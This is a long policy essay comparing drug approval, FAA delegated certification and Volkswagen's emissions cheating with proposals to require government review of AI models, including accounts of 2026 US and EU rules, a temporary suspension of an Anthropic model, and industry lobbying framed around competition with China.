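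The best evidence for the stricter approval rules is how many ineffective drugs passed the old ones. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* describes a review of the drugs the agency had approved between 1938 and 1962, which concluded that about a third of them did not work. Many companies had competed to sell drugs without finding out whether they worked, until the 1962 rules made them compete to produce evidence that they did.

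### What the delay cost patients

Patients can die waiting for a good drug as well as from taking a bad one. Companies introduced 233 drugs based on new substances in the United States between 1957 and 1961, but only 76 between 1967 and 1971.

The economist Sam Peltzman used the demand for medicines before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without that year's law, and he attributed the entire shortfall to the law. He estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year by not buying useless drugs. But they lost $300 million to $400 million because fewer drugs and less information reached them, and another $50 million because competition weakened. His estimated net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year.

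The $100 million looks low if a third of the older drugs didn't work. Peltzman had inferred it from sales. If exaggerated claims had fooled doctors, he reasoned, they should have bought less of a drug once they knew it better, and mostly they didn't. Senator Gaylord Nelson objected at a 1973 hearing that doctors often keep prescribing drugs that experts advise against. (The two findings are not quite in conflict, because the FDA's third includes new combinations of old drugs, while Peltzman counted new substances.)

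Peltzman's estimate of the losses has a different weakness. It counts everything that changed after 1962 as an effect of the law, including doctors' new wariness after thalidomide and any shortage of easy discoveries. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, compares the United States with Britain, where companies had access to the same science and had also experienced the thalidomide scare, but did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1971. From 1960–61 to 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell almost sixfold in the United States and almost threefold in Britain. The ratio of the two declines suggests that the American law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. The paper's fuller calculations put the increase at a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

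William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs themselves and concluded that Britain had gained more than it lost by approving them sooner than the United States. Between 1968 and 1972 the FDA approved no new drugs for heart disease, partly because a single suspicious official could block them. The agency first denied that American patients were missing anything, but the head of its drug bureau withdrew that denial in 1974. However, practolol, one of the heart drugs that Peltzman named as available only in Britain, turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975.

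Regulators find it hard to balance these mistakes because victims of a bad drug can testify, while people who die waiting for a good one usually don't know that the delay harmed them. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said he couldn't find a single congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug. But fast approval can be very valuable. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the quick approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

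### A deadline for the regulator

In 1992, after years of complaints about slow reviews, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide on 90% of applications within 12 months (later 10) for an ordinary drug and six months for an important one. If it missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

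Approvals began to bunch up just before the deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that an important drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. There had been no such peak before the deadlines were introduced.

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of the drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later had to be withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black box", the most serious warning on an American drug label. The figure for other drugs was 3%.

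The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. One of its deputy directors also objected that the agency approved the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline anyway, Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% among 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% among 226 others. That is about 13 drugs against 11, so a few disputed warnings matter, but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap between the rates.

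The 2012 study covered more years and found that the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline. The FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli again disagreed, in *Time Enough for Safety*. After correcting what they considered errors and accounting for other differences between the drugs, they found no robust or statistically significant link.

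Drugs approved near a deadline could have more safety problems even if reviewers did not rush. A drug with worrying or confusing evidence takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline, and it is also more likely to turn out dangerous. PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* summarises a study of 222 medicines whose results fit both this explanation and rushed review. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many safety problems later, but those reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as the rest, which suggests that speed alone does not make a review unsafe.

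Month-ends and holidays allow a better test of whether hurrying causes mistakes, because they have nothing to do with how risky a drug is. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that the drugs approved then cause more hospitalizations and deaths. This makes it fairly likely that hurried reviewers make more mistakes. It also means that regulators hurry even when no law requires it. None of these studies shows that the 1992 deadlines did more harm than good, since patients also got useful drugs more than a year sooner.

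### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

The FAA must approve the design of every new airliner, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it delegates some safety checks to the manufacturer's own employees. This is called delegated certification. The manufacturer first writes certification plans, which list the safety rules that apply to each part of the plane and how it will show that the part meets them. Its engineers then do the tests and analyses. For plans that the FAA has delegated, a separate group of company employees decides whether the results satisfy the rules. The FAA judges the results for the other plans itself and issues the final certificate.

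The FAA delegates most aircraft certification work to the manufacturer. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and had delegated 79 by November 2016. Those included the assessment of MCAS, the software that pushed the plane's nose down in its two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. An FAA office of 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did delegated work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

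The FAA could stop delegating safety checks, but its acting head told Congress in 2019 that this would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Delegation also has an advantage, because the people who build a new system often know it best. It becomes dangerous when the regulator no longer understands what it has delegated, but it doesn't by itself make flying unsafe, since American airliners became much safer during the decades when the FAA delegated most of its checks.

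Congress tightened oversight of aircraft manufacturers in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on new safety-critical features, and manufacturers must disclose any system that can move the controls without the pilot's command. The FAA approves each employee who does delegated work and assigns its own staff to advise them. Managers who interfere with these employees can be fined. The Act also forbids the FAA to pay its executives bonuses for meeting manufacturers' schedules.

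The reform seems to have helped without solving the problem. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganized the group to reduce interference, but that managers could still use pay and layoffs to retaliate against the employees who check planes for the government.

### What a gate would need for AI

An approval authority is useful only if it knows what product it is approving, has a test that predicts harm, employs people who can judge the results independently, and can refuse approval. Each of these is difficult with AI models.

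A drug's composition stays the same after the FDA approves it for particular uses, but an AI company can change its product's model, instructions, filters or tools overnight. OpenAI did this with an update that made GPT-4o more flattering. A regulator could approve a particular version and require a new review after any large change, but someone would have to decide what counts as large. Aviation regulators have not solved this problem either. The FAA approved the 737 MAX by amending a certificate first issued in 1967 instead of requiring a new one.

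Predicting harm is harder still. Drug companies give a drug to people and count who falls ill. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular injury, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (3 divided by the number of patients). An AI company can run many more tests, and if a model gives no dangerous answer in a million test conversations, the true rate is probably below 3 in a million. But a service with a billion conversations a day could still give up to 3,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers look for whatever the testers missed.

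Testing a model for dangerous abilities is more useful than testing whether it is safe, because the question is much narrower. An examiner can test whether a model can break into a well-defended computer, and require strong safeguards if it can. A model that doesn't break in isn't proven harmless, since a better prompt or tool might bring out the ability.

The FDA's drug centre had 2,395 employees in 2005. An AI regulator would find it hard to hire its own experts, because most people who could judge a frontier model work for the companies that build them, which pay far better than the government does. The regulator would therefore be tempted to delegate testing to those companies, and it would start with less knowledge of its own than the FAA had when it oversaw Boeing. Companies already test their own models, so delegation would mostly make their current practice official.

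Frequent releases would also make approval before sale difficult. Anthropic releases a flagship model every 33 days, so if each review took 30 days, a regulator would be reviewing one of its models about 90% of the time. The regulator would also have OpenAI's and Google's models to review.

### The rules for AI in December 2026

No American law requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests some models beforehand, but companies take part voluntarily.

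President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 would make such testing more regular without making it compulsory. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the order gave agencies 60 days to develop secret tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses these tests to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, then release the model to "trusted partners" before releasing it more widely.

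The order states that it cannot be used to create compulsory licensing. A company that refuses to take part faces no penalty, though Levi and colleagues point out that it may find it harder to win government contracts. The order also covers only cyberattacks, so it would do nothing about a chatbot that harms vulnerable teenagers.

European law is stricter, but it also doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, test the models for serious risks and reduce those risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

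Three American proposals would go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law.

| Measure | Status | Before a model's release | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 executive order | In force | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Not under the order |
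| EU AI Act | In force | The developer tests the model and notifies the Commission | Yes, but it needs no approval first |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Bill | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Bill | Advanced models need approval | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside the companies | Yes |

Only the MONITOR Act would require full approval before sale, as the FDA does for medicines. The SAFE AI Act would reverse delegated certification by placing government employees inside the company, so that the people doing the checks would not depend on the company for their careers. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and by then companies would probably have replaced today's models several times.

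### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

The American government had already shown in June 2026 that it could stop a model without any of these laws. Anthropic had given an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because it was so good at hacking. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable had the same underlying abilities as a new restricted model, Mythos 5, but more safeguards.

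According to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, which draws on news reports, the Commerce Department and CAISI tested Fable before its release, and Anthropic was "not told not to deploy". The process set out in the executive order did not exist yet, because Trump had signed the order only a week earlier.

Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon got Fable to reveal flaws in some software. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also builds its own models, told Anthropic. An independent security expert considered the findings unremarkable. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned them on a call with government officials arranged for another purpose, and the White House became alarmed. It had Amazon speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and reportedly involved the NSA.

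Officials then called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and Mythos for everyone. They could not immediately reach its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and reportedly explained little about their concerns. Anthropic argued that the findings were minor, but Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, didn't change their minds. On 12 June, with Trump's approval, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls. Amodei reportedly told Lutnick that this meant Anthropic couldn't have the model out, and Lutnick replied that this was the purpose of the controls.

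The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. That included Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company suspended access for all users. It sent senior staff to Washington, and within a week the company and the government were discussing how to measure the severity of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Then it lifted the controls, and Fable was available again on 1 July.

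Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to give the government new frontier models to test before their release. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for jailbreaks and a plan for responding to them. Bove writes that the market otherwise returned to where it had been before the government stepped in.

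It is still hard to say whether the government was right. A week into the suspension, Transformer noted that outsiders did not know whether Amazon had found a serious jailbreak, or any at all. It was also unclear whether officials were worried about security or simply disliked Anthropic, which had angered the White House by widening access to Mythos without telling it. Security experts led by Alex Stamos, Meta's former chief security officer, argued that the suspension hurt defenders more than attackers.

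The government's test before the release settled very little because nobody had said beforehand what would count as a failure. When a worrying finding emerged later, officials had no standard for judging it and Anthropic had no procedure for contesting it. Ford's engineers had the same difficulty with their crash tests. Officials also chose a crude tool in export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners but here took it away from Americans as well.

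The government stopped Fable, a frontier model, within three days of its release, far sooner than anyone stopped Vioxx. If Amazon's finding had been as serious as officials feared, acting in 90 minutes would have been sensible. Emergency powers are useful even where models need approval before release, since no test finds everything, but they are a poor substitute for that approval. A 30-day review before release would have taken longer than the suspension, but no customer would yet have built anything on Fable. If Fable had been an open-weight model, export controls on 12 June would have come too late, because its weights would have been public for three days.

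### The case for and against an FDA for AI

The best argument for requiring approval before sale is that the rule applies equally to rivals, so no company gains by skipping the test. Requiring approval also reverses the burden of proof that the *Challenger* engineers faced when they were expected to show that launching was unsafe. Merrell had to convince Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, that thalidomide was safe.

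The race would continue, because companies would hurry to apply and then press for an answer. The regulator could reduce this by reviewing rival models together and announcing its decisions on the same day. The rule for missed deadlines would also matter a great deal. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell its drug on day 61 if the FDA had not responded. An AI regulator with too few staff and a similar 30-day limit would approve many models it had not finished examining. Even without automatic approval, a regulator that loses money for every late decision may do the same.

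Cost is a serious objection to requiring approval. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the 1962 law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and a similar requirement for AI could leave the market to the few companies that can afford to meet it. Less competition might make those companies more careful, as it does in most of the economic models of races, but it would also raise prices. Waiting for approval would keep useful models from people who need them, including those trying to fix security flaws before attackers find them.

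Customers switch to new models so quickly that if only one company had to wait through a ten-month review like the FDA's, nobody would want its model by the time it was approved. If every company had to wait, the newest approved model would still be the best one available. Critics who say that models change too fast for any review have a stronger case when it comes to foreign rivals, because an American regulator can't stop people from downloading a Chinese open-weight model.

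The most serious objection is that the tests aren't good enough. A drug regulator without clinical trials would have to approve or reject drugs based on arguments, and an AI regulator would face much the same problem for many harms. Its approval might even make things worse by persuading customers that an unsafe model was safe. This is a good reason to start with a narrow approval requirement, covering testable abilities that could cause irreversible harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. For slower harms, it makes more sense to approve models provisionally and keep measuring their effects. Wardell similarly recommended releasing medicines earlier and then monitoring them more closely.

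### Models that nobody has released

Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which began during OpenAI's internal tests. AI companies also use their newest models to write code and do research, sometimes long before customers get them. A strict approval requirement could lengthen that period. A company waiting for approval could keep using its model to build the next one, out of public view, and a company that expected a refusal might not apply at all.

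Existing rules barely cover internal use. The EU's AI Act mostly leaves out models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they don't have to wait for a response.

American drug law had the same gap until 1962. Merrell could hand out thalidomide as an experiment even while Kelsey was refusing to let it be sold. Congress responded by making companies submit their plans before the first test on people. An AI regulator could likewise review a company's plans before it gave a new model access to the internet, let it work unsupervised on its own successor, or set thousands of copies to work together. This would be far more intrusive than checking finished products, and most internal experiments are harmless, so the rule would have to cover only the most capable models and the riskiest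 uses. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators could at least see such uses begin, unlike an examiner who first gets access to a model 30 days before its release.

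## Governments that protect their own firms: Volkswagen, Boeing and the AI rivalry with China

A government can have the power to stop a dangerous product and still not want to use it. This is most likely with a national champion, a firm whose success the government treats as a national interest. Volkswagen is a national champion in Germany, as Boeing is in the United States, and in both cases a foreign government acted before the home government did. In AI, American politicians often cite the rivalry with China as a reason to regulate the whole industry lightly.

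### Protecting a champion and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Officials may hope for jobs in the industry, or hear so much from its experts that they adopt its views. Capture usually happens quietly, but a government may protect a national champion openly and with voters' approval, and may overrule a regulator that has not been captured.

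Governments protect big exporters because these firms bring jobs and prestige, and because their engineers usually know more about the product than officials do. They can also argue that strict rules would help foreign competitors, which is hard to dismiss because it is sometimes true.

A government that protects its own firms may still be strict with foreign ones. In 2016 Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, reported that some Fiat diesels switched off their exhaust cleaning after about 22 minutes. The official test lasted about 20 minutes. Italy, which had approved the cars, defended them.

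Capture and national protection also need different remedies. A rule against officials taking jobs in the industry might reduce capture, but it wouldn't stop a head of government from protecting carmakers to save their workers' jobs.

### What European officials knew about diesel cars

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that recognised the official laboratory test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that form smog and damage health.

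The European Commission and national authorities had known since at least 2004 or 2005 that diesel cars in general were much dirtier on the road than in the laboratory, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017). In April 2012 the Commission's own research centre reported that one car met the emission limits only between 20 and 30°C, close to the temperatures used in the test. An official replied that this was "a clear case of hard cycle beating". Two senior officials in the same department later testified that nobody had told them about the exchange.

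Officials who knew about the gap did not necessarily know about Volkswagen's fraud. Most of them, like most outside experts, blamed an outdated test that carmakers could tune their engines to pass. But no European authority looked for defeat devices before September 2015, and the European Parliament did not accept the excuse that there had been no sign of them, because "evidence cannot be found unless it is sought".

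The German government denies that it knew about the cheating. Herbert Behrens, a Left Party politician who chaired the German parliament's inquiry, argues in *Abgasskandal* (2018) that it knew about the gap between test and road emissions by the summer of 2007 and had solid hints of defeat devices long before the scandal. He also argues that the KBA lacked the staff and expertise to find the devices. Behrens was dissenting for an opposition party, and the governing parties drew different conclusions from the same evidence. His claim about the gap fits the European Parliament's findings, but his claim about defeat devices is more contentious.

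Officials' reliance on the industry also delayed the obvious remedy, road testing. More than half the members of the Commission's working group on road tests came from carmakers and related companies, partly because the Commission had too few experts of its own. The Parliament found that the industry's representatives kept reopening questions the group had settled. When the road test arrived in 2017, new models could emit 2.1 times the legal limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The allowance was set to fall to 1.5 times the limit in 2020, six years after the road test was originally due to take effect.

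Other countries shared responsibility with Germany. Italy, Spain, France, Slovakia, Romania and Hungary blocked the majority needed for the first set of road-test rules, which delayed the vote.

The approval system also made national authorities compete. A carmaker could apply in any of the 28 member states, and approval in one was valid in all. The Parliament warned that a company could choose the authority with the lowest fees and the most flexible reading of the rules. New York's emissions-testing garages had a similar incentive to be lenient.

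### Germany's defence of its carmakers

Germany defended its carmakers most openly in a dispute over carbon dioxide emissions. In June 2013 most EU member states supported an average limit of 95 grams per kilometre for new cars by 2020, but Germany blocked the deal. Jobs & Hire's *Merkel Says Germany Blocked EU Car Emission Law to Save Jobs* (2013) reports that Chancellor Angela Merkel confirmed this was to protect jobs. The industry and its suppliers employed about 740,000 people in Germany, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *BMW shareholders give Merkel’s party $900K ahead of delayed car emission limits*.

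Germany blocked an agreement again that October, around the time that BMW's main shareholders gave Merkel's party €690,000. The donation was legal (DW 2013), though it looked terrible. It probably didn't change the policy, because Germany had already taken the same position in June. With 740,000 jobs at stake, Merkel already had a strong reason to take the industry's side.

Merkel had also defended German diesels abroad. At a breakfast in Beverly Hills in April 2010, she complained to Mary Nichols, who ran California's clean-air agency, that the state's limits on nitrogen oxides were hurting German carmakers. Nichols described the meeting in testimony to the German parliament, recorded in its *Stenografisches Protokoll der 27. Sitzung* (2017). Merkel's account was milder. She acknowledged saying that German diesels were unlikely to meet the tougher standards, according to Gardner Business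 Media's *Merkel Denies German Government Role in VW Diesel Scandal*.

This evidence shows that Volkswagen could reasonably expect sympathy at home, but not that Merkel knew about the defeat device or that her lobbying caused the fraud. The German state of Lower Saxony also owned enough of Volkswagen to block major decisions, and the state's premier sat on the company's supervisory board.

### Why Americans caught Volkswagen

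The Americans who exposed Volkswagen were trying to prove that diesels could be clean. John German worked for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that advises governments. He told the University of Michigan, in *The LSA Alum Who Exposed Volkswagen*, that he expected diesels sold in the United States to be clean because the rules there were stricter, and that he hoped the results would influence Europe. His group and West Virginia University drove cars up the West Coast with portable measuring equipment and found that the Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the legal limit.

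The researchers sent their results to Volkswagen and to federal and Californian regulators in May 2014. California's agency had already begun more intensive tests of its own. Nichols testified that Volkswagen stalled throughout 2014, with lost documents, slow answers and translation problems. Volkswagen then recalled the cars and updated their software, but the ones the agency tested in May 2015 still exceeded the limit and contained the defeat device.

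California could refuse to approve new cars until Volkswagen answered its questions. Claims Journal (2015) reports that Volkswagen admitted the cheating only when federal and Californian regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. Cars also needed approval before sale in Europe, so the power to refuse was not enough by itself. The American regulators were willing to use it, and they had results from their own laboratory and road tests.

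They also had less to lose, because California had few jobs in diesel cars and American carmakers sold hardly any. The evidence suggests that the regulators were not simply picking on a foreign company. In the late 1990s federal regulators had pursued makers of heavy truck engines, including American ones, over similar devices, in a case that cost the companies about $1 billion. Nichols said her agency had bought whichever diesel cars were easiest to get, and by 2017 it was also pursuing Fiat Chrysler.

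Volkswagen agreed to pay nearly $25 billion in the United States over its emissions scandal, according to Fox Business' *German Chancellor Angela Merkel to Testify on Volkswagen Emissions Scandal*. In March 2017 the European Parliament reported that member states had not fined any carmaker over the scandal. German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018, nearly three years after the Americans made the cheating public.

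### Who grounded the 737 MAX first

In March 2019 the United States seemed slow to act against its own company, Boeing. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March, the day after the plane's second fatal crash in less than five months. Britain, Australia and the European Union soon did the same. Fortune (2019) describes these groundings as a break with the custom of trusting the FAA's judgment of American planes.

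The FAA at first saw "no basis" for grounding the 737 MAX, according to Channels TV's *Key dates in the Boeing 737 MAX crisis* (2019). Boeing's chief executive defended the plane in a call with President Trump. On 13 March, Trump announced the grounding himself, shortly before the FAA issued its order. *U.S. Grounds Remaining Boeing Max 8s and 9s* (Polek, 2019) describes the FAA as the last authority in the world still letting the plane fly.

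The FAA may have waited to ground the 737 Max because it wanted stronger evidence that the two crashes had the same cause, rather than to protect Boeing. That is a questionable standard after 346 deaths, but Canada also waited until 13 March, and it had little reason to do Boeing a favour after a bitter trade dispute with the company only two years earlier. Travelweek's *Boeing and the worldwide grounding of the 737 Max* reports that Canada's transport minister changed his mind because of new data.

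China also had motives besides safety, since it was in a trade war with the United States and was developing an airliner to compete with the MAX. Its quick decision to ground the plane looks right in hindsight, because the FAA kept the MAX grounded for 20 months while Boeing fixed it. China's delay in letting the plane return is harder to explain by safety alone. According to The Fiji Times' *Boeing 737 MAX returns to China*, the FAA lifted its order in November 2020 and Europe followed in January 2021, but a Chinese airline did not fly the plane again until January 2023. The pandemic may account for some of the delay.

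The two days between China's grounding of the 737 MAX and America's probably made little difference to passengers. The loss of trust mattered more, because European regulators then insisted on reviewing Boeing's changes themselves instead of relying on the FAA.

### When foreign strictness is protectionism

Foreign regulators can also use safety or environmental rules to help their own industries. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency, which later helped catch Volkswagen, let most American refineries measure their petrol against the quality of what they had produced in the past, while most foreign refineries had to meet a fixed standard. Venezuela and Brazil complained, and in 1996 the World Trade Organization ruled that the United States had discriminated against them. Cleaner air was a legitimate aim, but the agency had no good reason to judge foreign petrol differently.

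China's rules on electric cars are a more ambiguous case. Fox Business reports that in early 2017 Merkel lobbied China's premier against a plan to require more electric cars. The plan could reduce pollution, but it would also help Chinese firms compete with German carmakers that were better at making engines, and China probably intended both effects.

A foreign regulator's evidence is usually easier to check than its motives. Anyone with a Volkswagen and portable equipment could repeat the road tests. A rule is also more credible if it applies equally to local firms than if in practice it affects only foreign ones.

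### How a 90-day review of AI models became 30 days

American politicians have made competition with China central to AI policy. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Company leaders also cite this competition in their arguments. In May 2023, Sam Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. In May 2025, at a hearing about competition with China, he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

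The clearest recent example is the executive order of June 2026, which set up voluntary government tests of frontier models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would reportedly have made the review compulsory. A later draft made it voluntary but gave the government 90 days with each model. Trump planned to sign that version on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day limit.

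Trump said he had worried that the earlier version "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the opposition was attributed to Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds AI models; Meta's Mark Zuckerberg; and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump. OpenAI reportedly supported the order. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders.

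These reports rely on unnamed sources, and they leave it unclear how much China mattered. Companies were also said to fear that a longer review would delay their products, and they would have feared that even if China built no AI at all. The argument about China may have persuaded Trump, or it may have been a more respectable way to make a commercial complaint. (A company could have declined a 90-day voluntary review as easily as a 30-day one, so the lobbying seems a little out of proportion.)

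### Lobbying, elections and state laws

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts about how the industry influences American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (steering what policymakers discuss and how they see it), and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. The interviews are evidence of what these experts considered important, but not of how often companies changed a law.

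The industry has since become much bolder about influencing elections. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a group of political action committees backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that it thought would help China overtake the United States. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI safety. In February 2026, however, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI rules. Spending on both sides makes Congress less likely to give every AI company the same favours, though politicians may still hesitate to oppose the richer side because it can spend more against them.

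The companies that want fewer rules have concentrated on state laws. They argue that 50 different sets of rules would slow American developers, while Chinese developers would have only one set to follow. A 2025 budget bill would have barred states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again citing the race with foreign adversaries.

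The Volkswagen case is a good argument for keeping state laws. Federal law lets California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, so the state had its own expert agency. For AI, however, California is in the same position as Lower Saxony, Volkswagen's home state, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters there. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024, he began by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He signed a milder law the next year. New York and the European Union have fewer developers to protect.

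Europe is the most plausible outside check on American AI companies, since it has a large market and can now fine them or restrict their models. Although American officials often call its technology rules protectionist, France, Germany and Italy sought weaker rules for AI in November 2023, partly to help two promising companies, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. They tried to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct.

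A European ban would also do less than California's refusal did. Volkswagen had to satisfy California to sell cars there, but a model withheld from Europe can still help someone elsewhere attack European computers. Europe might contribute most by publishing its test results. The defeat device was in cars around the world, and a fault that European testers find in a model will usually be present in the same model in America.

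### China reviews its models too

China regulates its AI developers, although people who oppose American rules sometimes talk as if it doesn't. Since August 2023, companies in China that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the government. In practice, this works much like requiring government approval before release.

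A 2024 technical standard requires companies to test a model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Companies also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. To stop companies from passing with a model that refuses everything, the standard also requires a separate set of at least 500 harmless questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them.

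These tests deal mostly with political content, discrimination and similar problems, and much less with whether a model could carry out a cyberattack. The 90% threshold would be far too low for testing that, because a model could pass while giving an unacceptable answer to one question in ten. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they do little to protect an American who downloads a Chinese model. Still, China's leading developers have stayed close to the frontier while facing a check before release that American developers don't, though nobody knows how much closer they would be without it.

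### When security fears tighten the rules

Rivalry can also make a government stricter with its own firms. Officials began work on the June order because they were alarmed by what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to computer security. Ten days after Trump signed it, his administration imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, then a leading American model.

Fear of foreign enemies doesn't always favour safety, however. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had punished Anthropic for refusing to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Tom's Hardware quotes an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who fears that the June order could also be used against companies in conflict with the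 administration.

The United States seems more protective of its lead in AI than of any single company. It has several leading developers, so restricting one for 19 days did little damage to that lead. Restricting all of them for months would do more damage.

### What a review would cost the United States

The competitive disadvantage created by a safety rule that applies only to American models depends on how far ahead those models are. Raschka calculates that the best Chinese model is 93 days behind, and Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind. If every American model had to wait for a review and Chinese models did not, the American lead in publicly released models would change as follows.

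| Length of review | If the lead is 93 days | If the lead is 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63 days ahead | 90 days ahead |
| 90 days | 3 days ahead | 30 days ahead |
| 300 days | 207 days behind | 180 days behind |

If every release comes 30 days late, the lead shrinks by 30 days in total, not by another 30 days with each new model.

On these figures, Trump's worry about the draft had some basis, because a compulsory 90-day review could have used up nearly the whole public lead. A 30-day review would leave most of it, while a ten-month review like the FDA's would give Americans a strong reason to download Chinese models.

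The loss from a review is probably smaller than the table shows. A company can keep using a model for its own research during the review, and the government would also have access to it. Some of the review could overlap with the company's own tests. Delaying American models might also slow Chinese ones, since developers learn from their rivals' products. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers.

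It also matters whether a lost month has lasting effects. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies in which better AI is used more widely, and wider use brings in experience and money for building still better AI. Under some assumptions the follower catches up as technology spreads, but under others even a modest lead grows until the follower can no longer compete.

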